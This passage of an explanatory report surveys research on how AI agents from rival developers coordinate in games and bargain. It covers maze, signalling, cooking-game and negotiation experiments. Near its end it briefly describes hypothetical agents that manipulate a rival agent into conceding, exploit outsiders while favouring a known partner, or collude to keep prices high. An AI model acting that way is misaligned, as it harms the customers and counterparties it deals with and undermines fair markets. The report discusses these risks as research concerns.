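For the 2015 simulation entrants, MacAlpine and Stone estimated the actual figures from 1,000 mixed games. An agent called FUT-K was expected to average +0.52 goals but averaged only +0.03, a teamwork score of −0.49. UT Austin Villa, from their own university, was expected to average +0.93 and averaged +1.18, a score of +0.25. Weaker agents tend to score better on this measure, and one of the weakest, HfutEngine3D, scored +0.65, so they adjusted the scores for skill. This put UT Austin Villa first among the entrants. Most of the low scorers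 got in their teammates' way when they went for the ball, while UT Austin Villa's agent deliberately avoided running into teammates.

Companies could use the same calculation. They would measure how well each agent works with copies of itself, predict how well mixed pairs should do, and look for agents that fall short of the prediction. Each company would need to submit only a running agent, not its weights or training methods.

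### How close the precedent is

The RoboCup drop-in games are the nearest physical precedent for agents from rival companies, because independent groups built the robots and nobody trained them together. But the robots had identical bodies, a fixed message format and a game whose rules every group knew. Robots on the same side also shared the goal of winning, even though they competed for individual rankings. Two agents negotiating a sale have less in common. However, many of the robots' failures came from poor vision and errors in locating themselves on the field, which matter little for software agents.

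The competition also grew under pressure that AI developers don't face. At first it was optional, and only six teams entered. The organisers then made it compulsory for every team in the league and loosely tied the results to qualification for the next year. By 2016 it was voluntary again, and almost all the teams applied.

In 2017 the organisers replaced the drop-in games with a Mixed Team Competition, in which pairs of rival teams signed up together in advance. *B-Human 2017*, by Röfer, Laue and colleagues, describes how B-Human joined another German team, HULKs. Each team kept its own code, and they shared only a communication protocol. They agreed on five roles for their six robots, with two robots sharing one defensive role. The active robot with the lowest number assigned the roles, so that two robots wouldn't follow different plans. If the goalkeeper announced that it would play the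 ball, the robot nearest the ball moved out of its way.

The two teams also chose each other partly because they were close enough to meet several times for testing. They won all three group games, 4–0, 2–1 and 5–0, and the final on penalties after a 2–2 draw, according to the RoboCup Standard Platform League's *results 2017*. Only four mixed teams took part, and nobody tested the same robots without joint preparation, so the results don't show how much the preparation helped. Two AI developers could copy the arrangement by agreeing on roles and messages, testing their agents together, and then each fixing its own agent privately.

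## How language-model agents from different developers work together

Language-model agents can work out a message format during a task because they can ask each other what they mean, whereas football robots need one that engineers write before the match. In some experiments, pairs of agents from different companies fail at a two-step guessing game, while in others such pairs cooperate almost as well as copies of one agent.

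### Solving a maze with half a map

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on mazes. Each maze was a six-by-six grid of text symbols, with walls in 30% of the cells and an average route of seven to nine steps. Two agents each received a copy with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could make only one at a time. They could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns. GPT-4.1 then extracted the route from each conversation.

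Pairs earned partial credit for getting close to the goal:

score = (a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. If the shortest route takes eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75.

Each model also solved mazes alone, first with the full map and then with both half-maps. The second test distinguishes a failure to combine the half-maps from a failure to cooperate. Half the models were almost perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with two halves. Nearly every model did worse working with a copy of itself than alone. The drop was especially large for small models distilled from bigger ones. GPT-5 scored 0.99 with a copy of itself, while GPT-5 nano scored 0.38.

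In one failed conversation, two agents used different coordinate conventions even though both were copies of Grok 3. The first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order, so the agents had no sign of the mismatch.

### Partners from other companies

Davidson and colleagues then paired everyday models from four companies. In the table, the agent in the left-hand column speaks first.

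| First speaker | With Grok 3 mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The cross-company pairs average 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the four models paired with their own copies. This comparison is too favourable to the cross-company pairs because two copies of Sonnet 4 sometimes explored the maze separately, which the grading program couldn't follow. Without Sonnet 4, the cross-company pairs average 0.75 and the same-model pairs 0.74. For these models, the loss came from working with any partner, and a partner from another company made it no worse.

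Weaker models did worse when paired with a model from another developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.36 and 0.39 with copies of themselves but averaged 0.30 together. Flash-Lite also did much better with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with GPT-4.1, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign that models work better within their own family. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also does better than GPT-4.1 when each works with copies of itself, so it may be a better partner regardless of family.

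Speaking order often mattered more than which company had developed the agents. Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.74 when Grok spoke first and 0.42 when GPT did. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In a typical opening, o3 defined a coordinate system, stated the starting position and asked for the missing cells, while GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols meant. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its looser style and planned only a step or so ahead.

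To test this explanation on a larger sample, the researchers had two language models label conversations from 53 pairings. They scored each pairing on habits such as sharing maps and agreeing on the start and goal. This score correlated with success (0.69). Planning several moves ahead helped only pairs that had also established this common ground. The analysis adjusted for model strength, but some other skill could still explain part of the correlation.

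As a remedy, they tried a relay in which o3 opened the conversation and a weaker model then took its place. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, and of two copies of Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote that message, so it couldn't reveal the route. The longer the weak models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped.

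A company could use the relay without a rival's consent by having its strongest model start each conversation and a cheaper one continue it. The company would lose much of the benefit if the rival's agent started the conversation.

The experiment may understate what careful agents can do, because the researchers told them the game was timed and that they should hurry. The models are also from 2025. GPT-5 still did well on larger mazes where many other pairs failed, but the researchers paired it only with other OpenAI models.

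### A signal with no agreed meaning

Agents that can talk can repair a misunderstanding. Hayler and colleagues mostly removed that option by using nine small games, each isolating one coordination problem. The Cat and Dog game is the animal-guessing game from the discussion of off-belief learning, with two payoffs changed. Removing a wall to show Bob the animal loses 5 points instead of 3, and declining to guess earns 0.5 instead of 1. Alice can still signal with a light without losing points, or end the game to earn 1 point, and Bob's guess still earns or loses 10 points.

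If p is the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice meant it, signalling earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

With no agreed code, the chance p that Bob understands Alice's signal is 0.5, and signalling earns 0 on average. Removing the wall always earns −5 + 10 = 5, so signalling is better only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob will understand. If Bob is cautious and declines to guess, a signal earns 0.5, less than ending the game would.

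Most of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on means cat" because turning the light on seemed to match the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that a light is an active warning and guessed dog.

Hayler and colleagues measured these habits by giving each model the same situation 100 times. Several models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. Two much smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it more than 95% of the time.

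Newer models were not consistently better. The table shows the share of games in which Alice removed the wall, at three settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped these three models, especially Opus 5, but made the smaller GPT-5 mini worse. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini more often invented a code and assumed its partner would use it too.

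When the researchers told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, even though one might expect copies of a model to find the same code natural.

The researchers also asked models to write a program for both roles in a single attempt. In Cat and Dog, these programs scored an average of 9.75 when paired with themselves, 2.41 with another program by the same model, and −0.51 with programs by other companies' models. Many relied on alphabetical order, where cat comes before dog and "off" before "on". Some matched the first animal to the first light setting, while others matched it to "on". Even the same alphabetical rule could fail between languages, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

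Names and order can also help agents coordinate. In a similar game with cards and letters, agents from different companies averaged 9.53, compared with 8 for the safe plan, because most of them matched the options in the same order. But a meaningful label can lead an agent to pass up a higher payoff. When one lever had a slightly higher payoff and another had a big red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the one with the higher payoff.

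### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose a short shared text called a coordination-friendly definition. Their handwritten version, which doesn't mention cats, dogs or lights, rules out any signal the agents could swap for an equivalent one and any division of roles they could just as well reverse.

Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played the game Cat and Dog in every combination. Cross-company pairings averaged 2.9 points without the shared text, while every pairing scored exactly 5 with it. Giving the agents examples of good coordination in other games raised the cross-company average to 4.8, but individual pairings still ranged from −1 to 7. Each figure comes from only five games, so the identical scores with the shared text are more convincing than the differences between the other averages.

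The text can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game like Cat and Dog, partners can work out a code in the early rounds and use it for the rest. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the text. With it, they averaged 50.0 because they gave up points to reveal the answer every time. In another game, two agents had to cross a bridge that broke if both stayed on it. With the text, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast apparently stopped breaking the bridge, but they more often stood still, each waiting for the other to go first.

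An automated search found a text about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one. It tells agents to prefer actions that would make sense under several plausible interpretations. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this version than with the handwritten one, even though the search had used only two of the games. Neither version much improved programs written in one attempt, except in a few games.

Rival developers that adopted such a text would have to agree on how cautious it should be, because a sentence that prevents a bad guess can also stop two agents from learning a useful code.

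### Policies that agents write as code

Coding agents did far better in late 2026. Chirra and colleagues gave each agent a description of a game, a workspace and up to two hours to write a program that plays it. The agent could run its program against a copy, study the results and revise the program. It was told to do well with independently written partners, but it could not test against any. The finished program played without help from the model.

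Each model wrote six programs in separate sessions, from differently worded instructions. The table gives scores for a program paired with a copy of itself, then for programs from separate sessions paired with each other. The first column gives the best score that earlier methods achieved when agents from different training runs were paired.

| Game | Best earlier method, between runs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
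|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, demonstration | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Overcooked V2, costly button | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Overcooked V2, delivery feedback | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, with memory aid | 4.8 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, without memory aid | 0.3 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 7.1 / 6.9 |

Programs written by different models also worked together. Across the Overcooked V2 and Yokai versions tested, they scored higher than the best earlier method had when agents from its separate runs were paired. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest of any pair of different models. Some other pairings scored lower than copies of one program. Weaker models also lost more points when programs from their own separate sessions were paired. In the delivery-feedback kitchen, a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash program scored 111 with a copy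 of itself, but programs from different sessions scored 53 together.

The delivery-feedback kitchen is the hardest test for programs that have never played together, because the cook who knows the recipe has no preset way to communicate it. One of Astra's programs solved this by experimenting during the game. It placed a marker on a counter and watched which ingredient the other cook added to the pot. If the other cook added the right ingredient, the program used that marker again, and if nothing happened, it tried another marker. When it played the cook who didn't know the recipe, the program treated a changed marker as a possible correction and could put aside a dish it had already started. Two such programs can adjust to each other without agreeing on a code beforehand.

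The models might have remembered solutions from their training data, so Chirra and colleagues questioned them about the game. Both Claude models named all six standard kitchens, but Astra named none and still beat every earlier method. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. In Block Grid, programs from separate sessions scored 66 for Astra and 64 for Fable, compared with 31 for ordinary self-play networks. In Pipeline Cook, the scores were 77, 75 and 36. Memorised solutions can't easily explain those results, though general knowledge about cooking games may have helped.

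### Conventions in plain language

Hanabi players often agree on what hints mean before they start. Chirra and colleagues gave some agents a beginner's guide to one such system, the H-group conventions. For example, a player normally discards their oldest card without a hint first, so a hint that touches this card can mean "keep it" instead of "play it". The table compares scores with and without the guide.

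| Model | Between sessions | With the Will-Hanabi bot | With human-trained bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.19 → 0.93 | 1.80 → 1.28 | 4.88 → 1.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.74 → 18.26 | 7.42 → 18.54 | 15.53 → 16.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.35 → 19.09 | 12.38 → 18.21 | 18.60 → 17.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.43 → 21.11 | 12.09 → 19.98 | 17.02 → 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 → 20.80 | 14.87 → 20.25 | 19.34 → 18.17 |

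The guide brought the four stronger models close to 21.05, the score the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows these conventions, gets when playing with its own copy. It made little consistent difference with the human-trained bots, presumably because the people they imitate don't all play that way. The guide hurt the weakest model, Luna. When questioned without the guide, the four models tested earned 83–89% of the points for recalling the conventions but only 42–75% for applying them in examples.

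Without the guide, the coding agents' programs scored below the best trained networks, which reach about 24 between runs. Chirra and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a network through self-play while also rewarding it for choosing the program's moves. The network minimises

L = L(self-play) − 0.2 × average of log π(a_code | h)

where L(self-play) is the ordinary training loss and π(a_code | h) is the probability the network gives to the program's action after history h. With Astra's program as the guide, the network scored 24.14 between runs, 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot and 21.75 with the human-trained bots. No other method tested did as well with either kind of outside partner.

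Two companies could copy this arrangement by publishing a document and privately training their agents to follow it. A document for coding agents might specify how an agent announces a change to a data format, or which agent gives way when both try to edit the same file. Each company would have to check that its smaller models could follow the document.

### Why the results differ

Better models account for much of the improvement. Chirra and colleagues had three OpenAI models write programs in a single pass, as in the earlier study, and compared these programs with those the same models produced after testing. All scores below are between sessions.

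| Game | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, demonstration | 56 → 85 | 88 → 174 | 151 → 191 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, with memory aid | 0.3 → 0.7 | 3.6 → 4.7 | 5.7 → 7.3 |
| Hanabi, no guide | 7.0 → 13.2 | 15.7 → 18.7 | 18.9 → 19.4 |

Testing and revision improved results in 25 of 30 comparisons. Even so, Astra's untested programs beat the strongest earlier trained method in nine of ten games, and they beat Luna's tested programs in all three games in the table. Access to coding tools alone made little difference, since the agents' first drafts were usually no better than programs written in one pass.

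Newer models and more testing don't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because GPT-5.6 Sol had opposite results in them. In Cat and Dog, it almost always sent an ambiguous signal. The costly-button kitchen poses a similar choice, since the informed cook can give up 5 points to display the recipe. Sol's untested programs scored 130 in that kitchen, both with themselves and with programs from other sessions, which suggests that they didn't depend on a private code.

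The size of the penalties may be part of the reason. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a correct soup still earns 15 after the 5-point penalty for pressing the button to reveal the recipe. Relying on a signal the players hadn't agreed on would do better only if the probability p of a correct soup were above 0.875 (40p − 20 > 15), compared with 0.75 in Cat and Dog. Hayler and colleagues noticed that models were reluctant to accept the penalty for removing the wall, and the button's penalty is half as large relative to the prize. The kitchen game also lasts long enough for a cook to earn back the points lost on one reveal and to correct mistakes. Nobody has tested these explanations by giving one model the same game with different penalties.

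Writing code helps when an agent can run thousands of games and look for failures before it meets a partner. Fable, for example, wrote its own alternative partners, found that some misread its signals, and added a way to switch codes. Live agents can seldom rehearse this way, but unlike the programs, they can ask questions. In the earlier study, models that wrote programs also seemed to rely on arbitrary codes more than models that chose each move live, so writing code is not an advantage in itself.

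Shared pretraining probably helps too, since developers all train on much of the same public text. This compatibility may weaken if companies train their agents more heavily with copies of themselves. When Chirra and colleagues asked agents only for the highest score with a copy, more capable models earned more with copies but lost more when paired with programs from other sessions. The same models can therefore produce compatible or incompatible agents, depending on the goal their developer sets.

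### From games to paid work

The kitchen and card games come with complete rules, a known reward and a simulator. Agents working on a shared codebase have none of these in full. Each may have instructions from its own customer that the other can't read, and a program can pass its tests without being what the customer wanted. The agents also can't practice thousands of times on an accurate simulation of the project and the people involved.

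The coding agents also knew that their partners would be independently written, and all the partners were working toward the same score. In ordinary use, an agent may not know whether its partner is a copy of itself, a rival's agent or a person, and the partner may have reasons to mislead it.

More realistic studies of paired coding agents, by Khatua and colleagues and by Mediratta and colleagues, have already exposed some of these problems. Like the maze results, their findings suggest that agents need to get better at working with any partner, including their own copies. A company can train that skill without working with other developers.

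The games give a rough idea of what joint training might add. Self-play networks train with the partners they will have in the test, much as two companies' agents would in a joint run. In Block Grid, self-play networks scored 90, and the best programs from separate sessions of one model scored 69, or 23% less. In Pipeline Cook, the separate programs scored only about 4% less than self-play networks. In Hanabi, the separate programs scored about 20% less than self-play networks without the guide, but networks trained with the help of a program that followed the guide came within 2%.

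These gaps are between separate sessions of one model, so the gap between two companies' agents could be larger. Measuring it would not require a joint project. Chirra and colleagues ran their main experiments on ordinary subscriptions costing about $200 a month each, so any developer could have its rivals' agents write programs for a new task and test its own against them, if the rivals' terms allow it.

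## Bargaining between agents trained apart

Agents that work for different owners rarely share a score. A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale, but every extra dollar on the price goes from the buyer's owner to the seller's. This makes the sale a mixed-motive task, in which agents gain from agreeing but prefer different agreements.

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $60 for a camera and a buyer would pay up to $110. They can trade at $90, where the seller gains $30 and the buyer gains $20, or at $80, where the seller gains $20 and the buyer gains $30. If they don't agree on a price, neither gains anything. Two companies each use self-play to train an agent for both roles. Both prices give a total gain of $50, so each training run settles on one by chance, and the agent learns to refuse the other. When the two companies' agents meet, they expect the same price only half the time,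 so their average total gain is $25 instead of $50.

Zero-shot coordination methods don't solve this bargaining problem, because they assume that the agents share a score. Drivers don't care which side of the road they use, so any published rule suits them, but an agent that concedes on the camera's price costs its owner $10. In the animal-guessing game, Alice gains by showing Bob what she sees, but a buyer's agent that reveals its $110 limit invites the seller's agent to ask for $110. The agents can discuss the price, but each has a reason to insist that it will never change its offer.

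The two agents could toss a coin that both can see, which would give each side 2.5 on average. This compromise is obvious because the two deals are symmetric, but most real deals lack that symmetry.

### Incompatible ideas of a fair split

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers companies that train negotiating agents separately and release them without agreeing on what counts as fair. In one of its games, the two possible agreements give the players gains of (4, 1) and (2, 2). Maximising the total favours the first, and maximising the worse-off player's gain favours the second. A third principle, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is to maximise the product of the two gains. It favours a coin toss between the agreements, because the average gains of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either agreement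 alone. A company could reasonably defend any of these principles, but agents that follow different ones may fail to agree even though neither is greedy.

Stastny and colleagues compared pairs of agents trained together with pairs trained apart. One of their algorithms, LOLA, has each agent account for how its actions will affect what its partner learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the one obvious good outcome, LOLA agents from separate runs still cooperated. In the repeated (4, 1) or (2, 2) game, separate runs settled on different agreements, and their agents often did badly when paired. Across the bargaining games, training apart hurt results only slightly when both agents followed the same principle, but a lot when they followed different ones.

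Their other algorithm cooperates according to a chosen principle and punishes a partner that departs from it, so it can mistake a different idea of fairness for cheating. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave the agent a set of acceptable principles. If its partner seems to be following a different principle, the agent chooses again at random from its set, and it punishes only genuine defection.

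The test used a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. The players must collect some coins together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Each player can collect certain other coins alone. In the table, 1 is the best possible result under either principle and 0 is complete failure.

| First player's principle | Second player maximises the total | Second player limits inequality | Second player accepts either |
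|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Limits inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score of 0.12 probably arises because the player who gains less takes a coin alone to even things up, and the other player punishes this. When the principles are swapped, the player who could claim compensation never does, so no conflict arises. Making just one of the clashing agents flexible raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent is flexible.

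These agents were small networks that knew each other's rewards and chose between two principles supplied by the researchers. Language models may follow a principle less reliably. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes language-model agents that negotiated allocations under different fairness principles. Giving an agent a principle did not reliably produce the result that principle favours, partly because its partner seemed to have its own inclination to help the worst off.

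### The cost of being flexible

A flexible agent is easy to exploit. Suppose two agents are bargaining over the price of a camera, and a firm agent always insists on the price its owner prefers. A flexible agent accepts a firm agent's price, but tosses a coin to settle the price with another flexible agent.

| | Against a firm agent | Against a flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm agent earns | 0 | 3 |
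| Flexible agent earns | 2 | 2.5 |

If a fraction q of counterparts are firm, firmness pays when

3(1 − q) > 2q + 2.5(1 − q)

which means q below 0.2. A company whose rivals all release flexible agents therefore gains by making its own agent firm. Once a fifth of agents are firm, neither choice is better. Two firm agents then meet in 4% of negotiations, and the average total is 4.8 out of 5. Even with some exploitation, this is far better than the 2.5 that inflexible agents get. It does assume that a flexible agent can recognise a firm one before either walks away.

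### Negotiations between different companies' models

Today's language models seem flexible about price. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek bargain in every combination, across 15,000 negotiations. The most successful model, which won the largest share of the gains and the most deals, opened far above its cost as a seller and then made measured concessions. The model that conceded most readily did worst as a buyer on both measures. High opening prices evidently didn't drive these buyers away, whereas the buyer's agent in the first section left when it saw a price of $100.

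Separate training may affect how agents split the gains from a deal more than whether they reach one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer negotiated over the quantity and price of goods, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Models paired with copies of themselves agreed in 98.9% of negotiations. The buyer's average share of the gains was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen.

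When the three companies' best models faced each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points. Gemini took 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen kept only 27% as a seller. Qwen's low share was partly foreseeable from self-play, where its sellers kept about 30% on average against copies of themselves.

When two models from the same company bargain, the stronger one tends to get the better deal. In two of the four markets in Project Deal, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the larger Opus 4.5. The stronger model got better deals, and the people on the losing side didn't notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Liang and Xu found the same pattern between two OpenAI models, but Qwen's results show that it doesn't always hold between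 models from different companies.

The least capable model from each company also accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of Liang and Xu's negotiations, while the most capable ones never did. A high agreement rate can therefore be a sign of poor bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers, whereas programs built to maximise their gains often rejected them. If companies train their models to bargain harder, agreement may become less common.

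*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports higher deal rates between models of one family than between different models, with GPT-4o mini as the only exception. This is the most direct sign that separate training makes deals less likely, though models of one family may also reach more deals because they are more alike in ability. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), driving agents agreed in only 750 of 1,080 trials. They generally agreed more often when their instructions stressed fairness than when both had aggressive goals.

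Scripted counterparts can hide such problems. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bargained with scripted suppliers, and only 73 of 12,060 completed sessions with honest suppliers ended without a deal. The quality of the deals varied much more between models, from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7 on a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50.

### Training against a mixed pool

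A company can prepare its agent for unfamiliar agents by training it against many kinds of partner. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, the Google research on diverse pools mentioned in the first section. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. In each round, each agent earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1.

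Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed programs. Five randomly drawn numbers set each program's chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents had to work out from a partner's moves which kind it was.

Weis and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, A2C, and a new one called Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent has a model that predicts the next moves and rewards. Before each move, it uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value Q(x, a) of each action a after history x. It then chooses with probability

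π(a | x) ∝ p(a | x) × exp(β × Q(x, a))

where p is the model's own prediction of what the agent would do and β is 0.01. If p gives cooperation and defection equal chances, and their estimated values are 12 and 2, the chance of cooperating rises from 50% to about 52.5%. The model then trains on the new games, so its next prediction starts from the improved behaviour. Thirty repetitions can turn such small shifts into a large one.

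Agents trained in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with both algorithms. Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. When they told the agents who their partners were, the agents ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when they removed the fixed programs and trained two learning agents only with each other.

The proposed explanation has three steps. Varied partners teach an agent to adapt during a game, but an adaptive agent can be pushed into accepting a bad deal. A new agent trained against a frozen adaptive one learned to push it this way and took more than its fair share. When two such agents met, each pressed the other to cooperate, and further training strengthened the cooperation, but with the A2C training algorithm some of these pairs later went back to defecting.

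The networks were tiny compared with language models, and the prisoner's dilemma has only one cooperative outcome, so the study doesn't show that a mixed pool would teach agents to agree on a camera's price. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could get similar effects with standard algorithms such as GRPO and partners that differ in their instructions or fine-tuning. Bergemann and colleagues trained small Qwen models to bargain, first on examples and then with GRPO against one frozen frontier model. Training on examples roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. GRPO then restored the deals but lost some of the gains. Bergemann and colleagues recommend training against more varied opponents in future.

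### The Concordia contest

Variety in training helps only if it covers what the agent later meets. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that tested this with 25 teams. The teams wrote software around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. Their agents faced unfamiliar partners in new versions of five situations, including haggling over fruit, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages. Copies of a team's agent made up most of the group in some tests, while in others the agent was in the minority.

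The average score was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline that tried to act rationally. Agents typically scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in situations that required skills such as persuasion or negotiation. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests they had fitted their agents too closely to the practice partners and settings. All the agents used the same model, which is now old and weak, so the results are weak evidence about differences between companies.

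### Changing the rules of the encounter

Agents may also cooperate better if the platform where they meet changes their incentives. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in four games where each player is tempted to take advantage of the others. The models played in every combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. A score of 0 is the result when everyone defects, and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates.

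| Mechanism | What it adds | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Extended reputation | New partners each round, with their records and their past partners' records | 0.227 | Not tested |
| Simple reputation | New partners each round, with their own recent records | 0.321 | Not tested |
| Repetition | More rounds with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
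| Mediation | A third party that can act for agents that choose to delegate | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | Payments that depend on what each agent does | 0.801 | 0.999 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a market in which models that earn more become more common. This reduced cooperation when there was no mechanism, but raised it almost to the maximum when there was repetition, mediation or contracts.

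A contract works by making defection less rewarding than cooperation. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner 0. If the agents agree that a lone defector must pay its partner 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then better whatever the partner does.

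In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts did best because they make the new incentives explicit, whereas an agent has to interpret a reputation. Tewolde also cautions that the ranking applies only to these versions of each mechanism. A better reputation system might include a shared rule for judging past behaviour.

Contracts don't guarantee an even split. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, more than it would earn if everyone cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557 because it was sometimes too generous. To choose a contract, each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and chance broke any ties. In the camera example, if each agent voted only for its preferred price, this procedure would amount to the coin toss and give each side 2.5 on average. Rivals could accept such a procedure without joint training, but the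 platform would have to enforce the result.

### What joint training might teach

The pairs that Stastny and colleagues trained together reached good agreements, and pairs trained apart on the same principle did only slightly worse. Companies could therefore probably get most of the benefit of joint training by publishing a common principle for dividing gains. A company whose agents serve both buyers and sellers has some reason to accept such a principle, since a rule that favours sellers would help some of its customers and hurt others.

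Joint training could even make matters worse. When Weis and colleagues trained two selfish learners only with each other, both learned to defect. Two companies might get the same result if they trained their agents together using ordinary algorithms and separate rewards. They would do better to include many other training partners, but each company could do that without the other.

One company could also use the run to train its rival's agent to give in, as in the earlier example of a seller's agent that learns to give steep discounts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course, calls this tactic opponent shaping. The harm could spread to deals with other companies. If company A's buyer learned to pay $90 because company B's seller never accepted less, then after release it might also pay $90 to a third company's seller that would have accepted $80.

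Another risk is that an agent could recognise its training partner and split gains fairly with it, but bargain hard with everyone else. Hiding the companies' names during training would help, though an agent might still recognise a partner from its writing style. An agent trained against a rival's frozen agent could also learn to exploit it, as Weis and colleagues' new agents did with a frozen partner. Sellers' agents that cooperate too well with each other could also keep prices high, as explained in the section on competition law.

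No published experiment appears to have trained two companies' language-model agents together and then tested how they treat a third company's. Such a test should compare deals with partners to deals with outsiders, measuring both how many the agents close and how the gains are split, because an agent that exploits outsiders may still close every deal.

Customers could undo some of what joint training teaches. In Liang and Xu's experiments, how patient each side was instructed to be accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how gains were split, far more than the models' ability. If two companies trained their agents to divide gains evenly, a customer might still shift the split by telling one agent that it can wait indefinitely.
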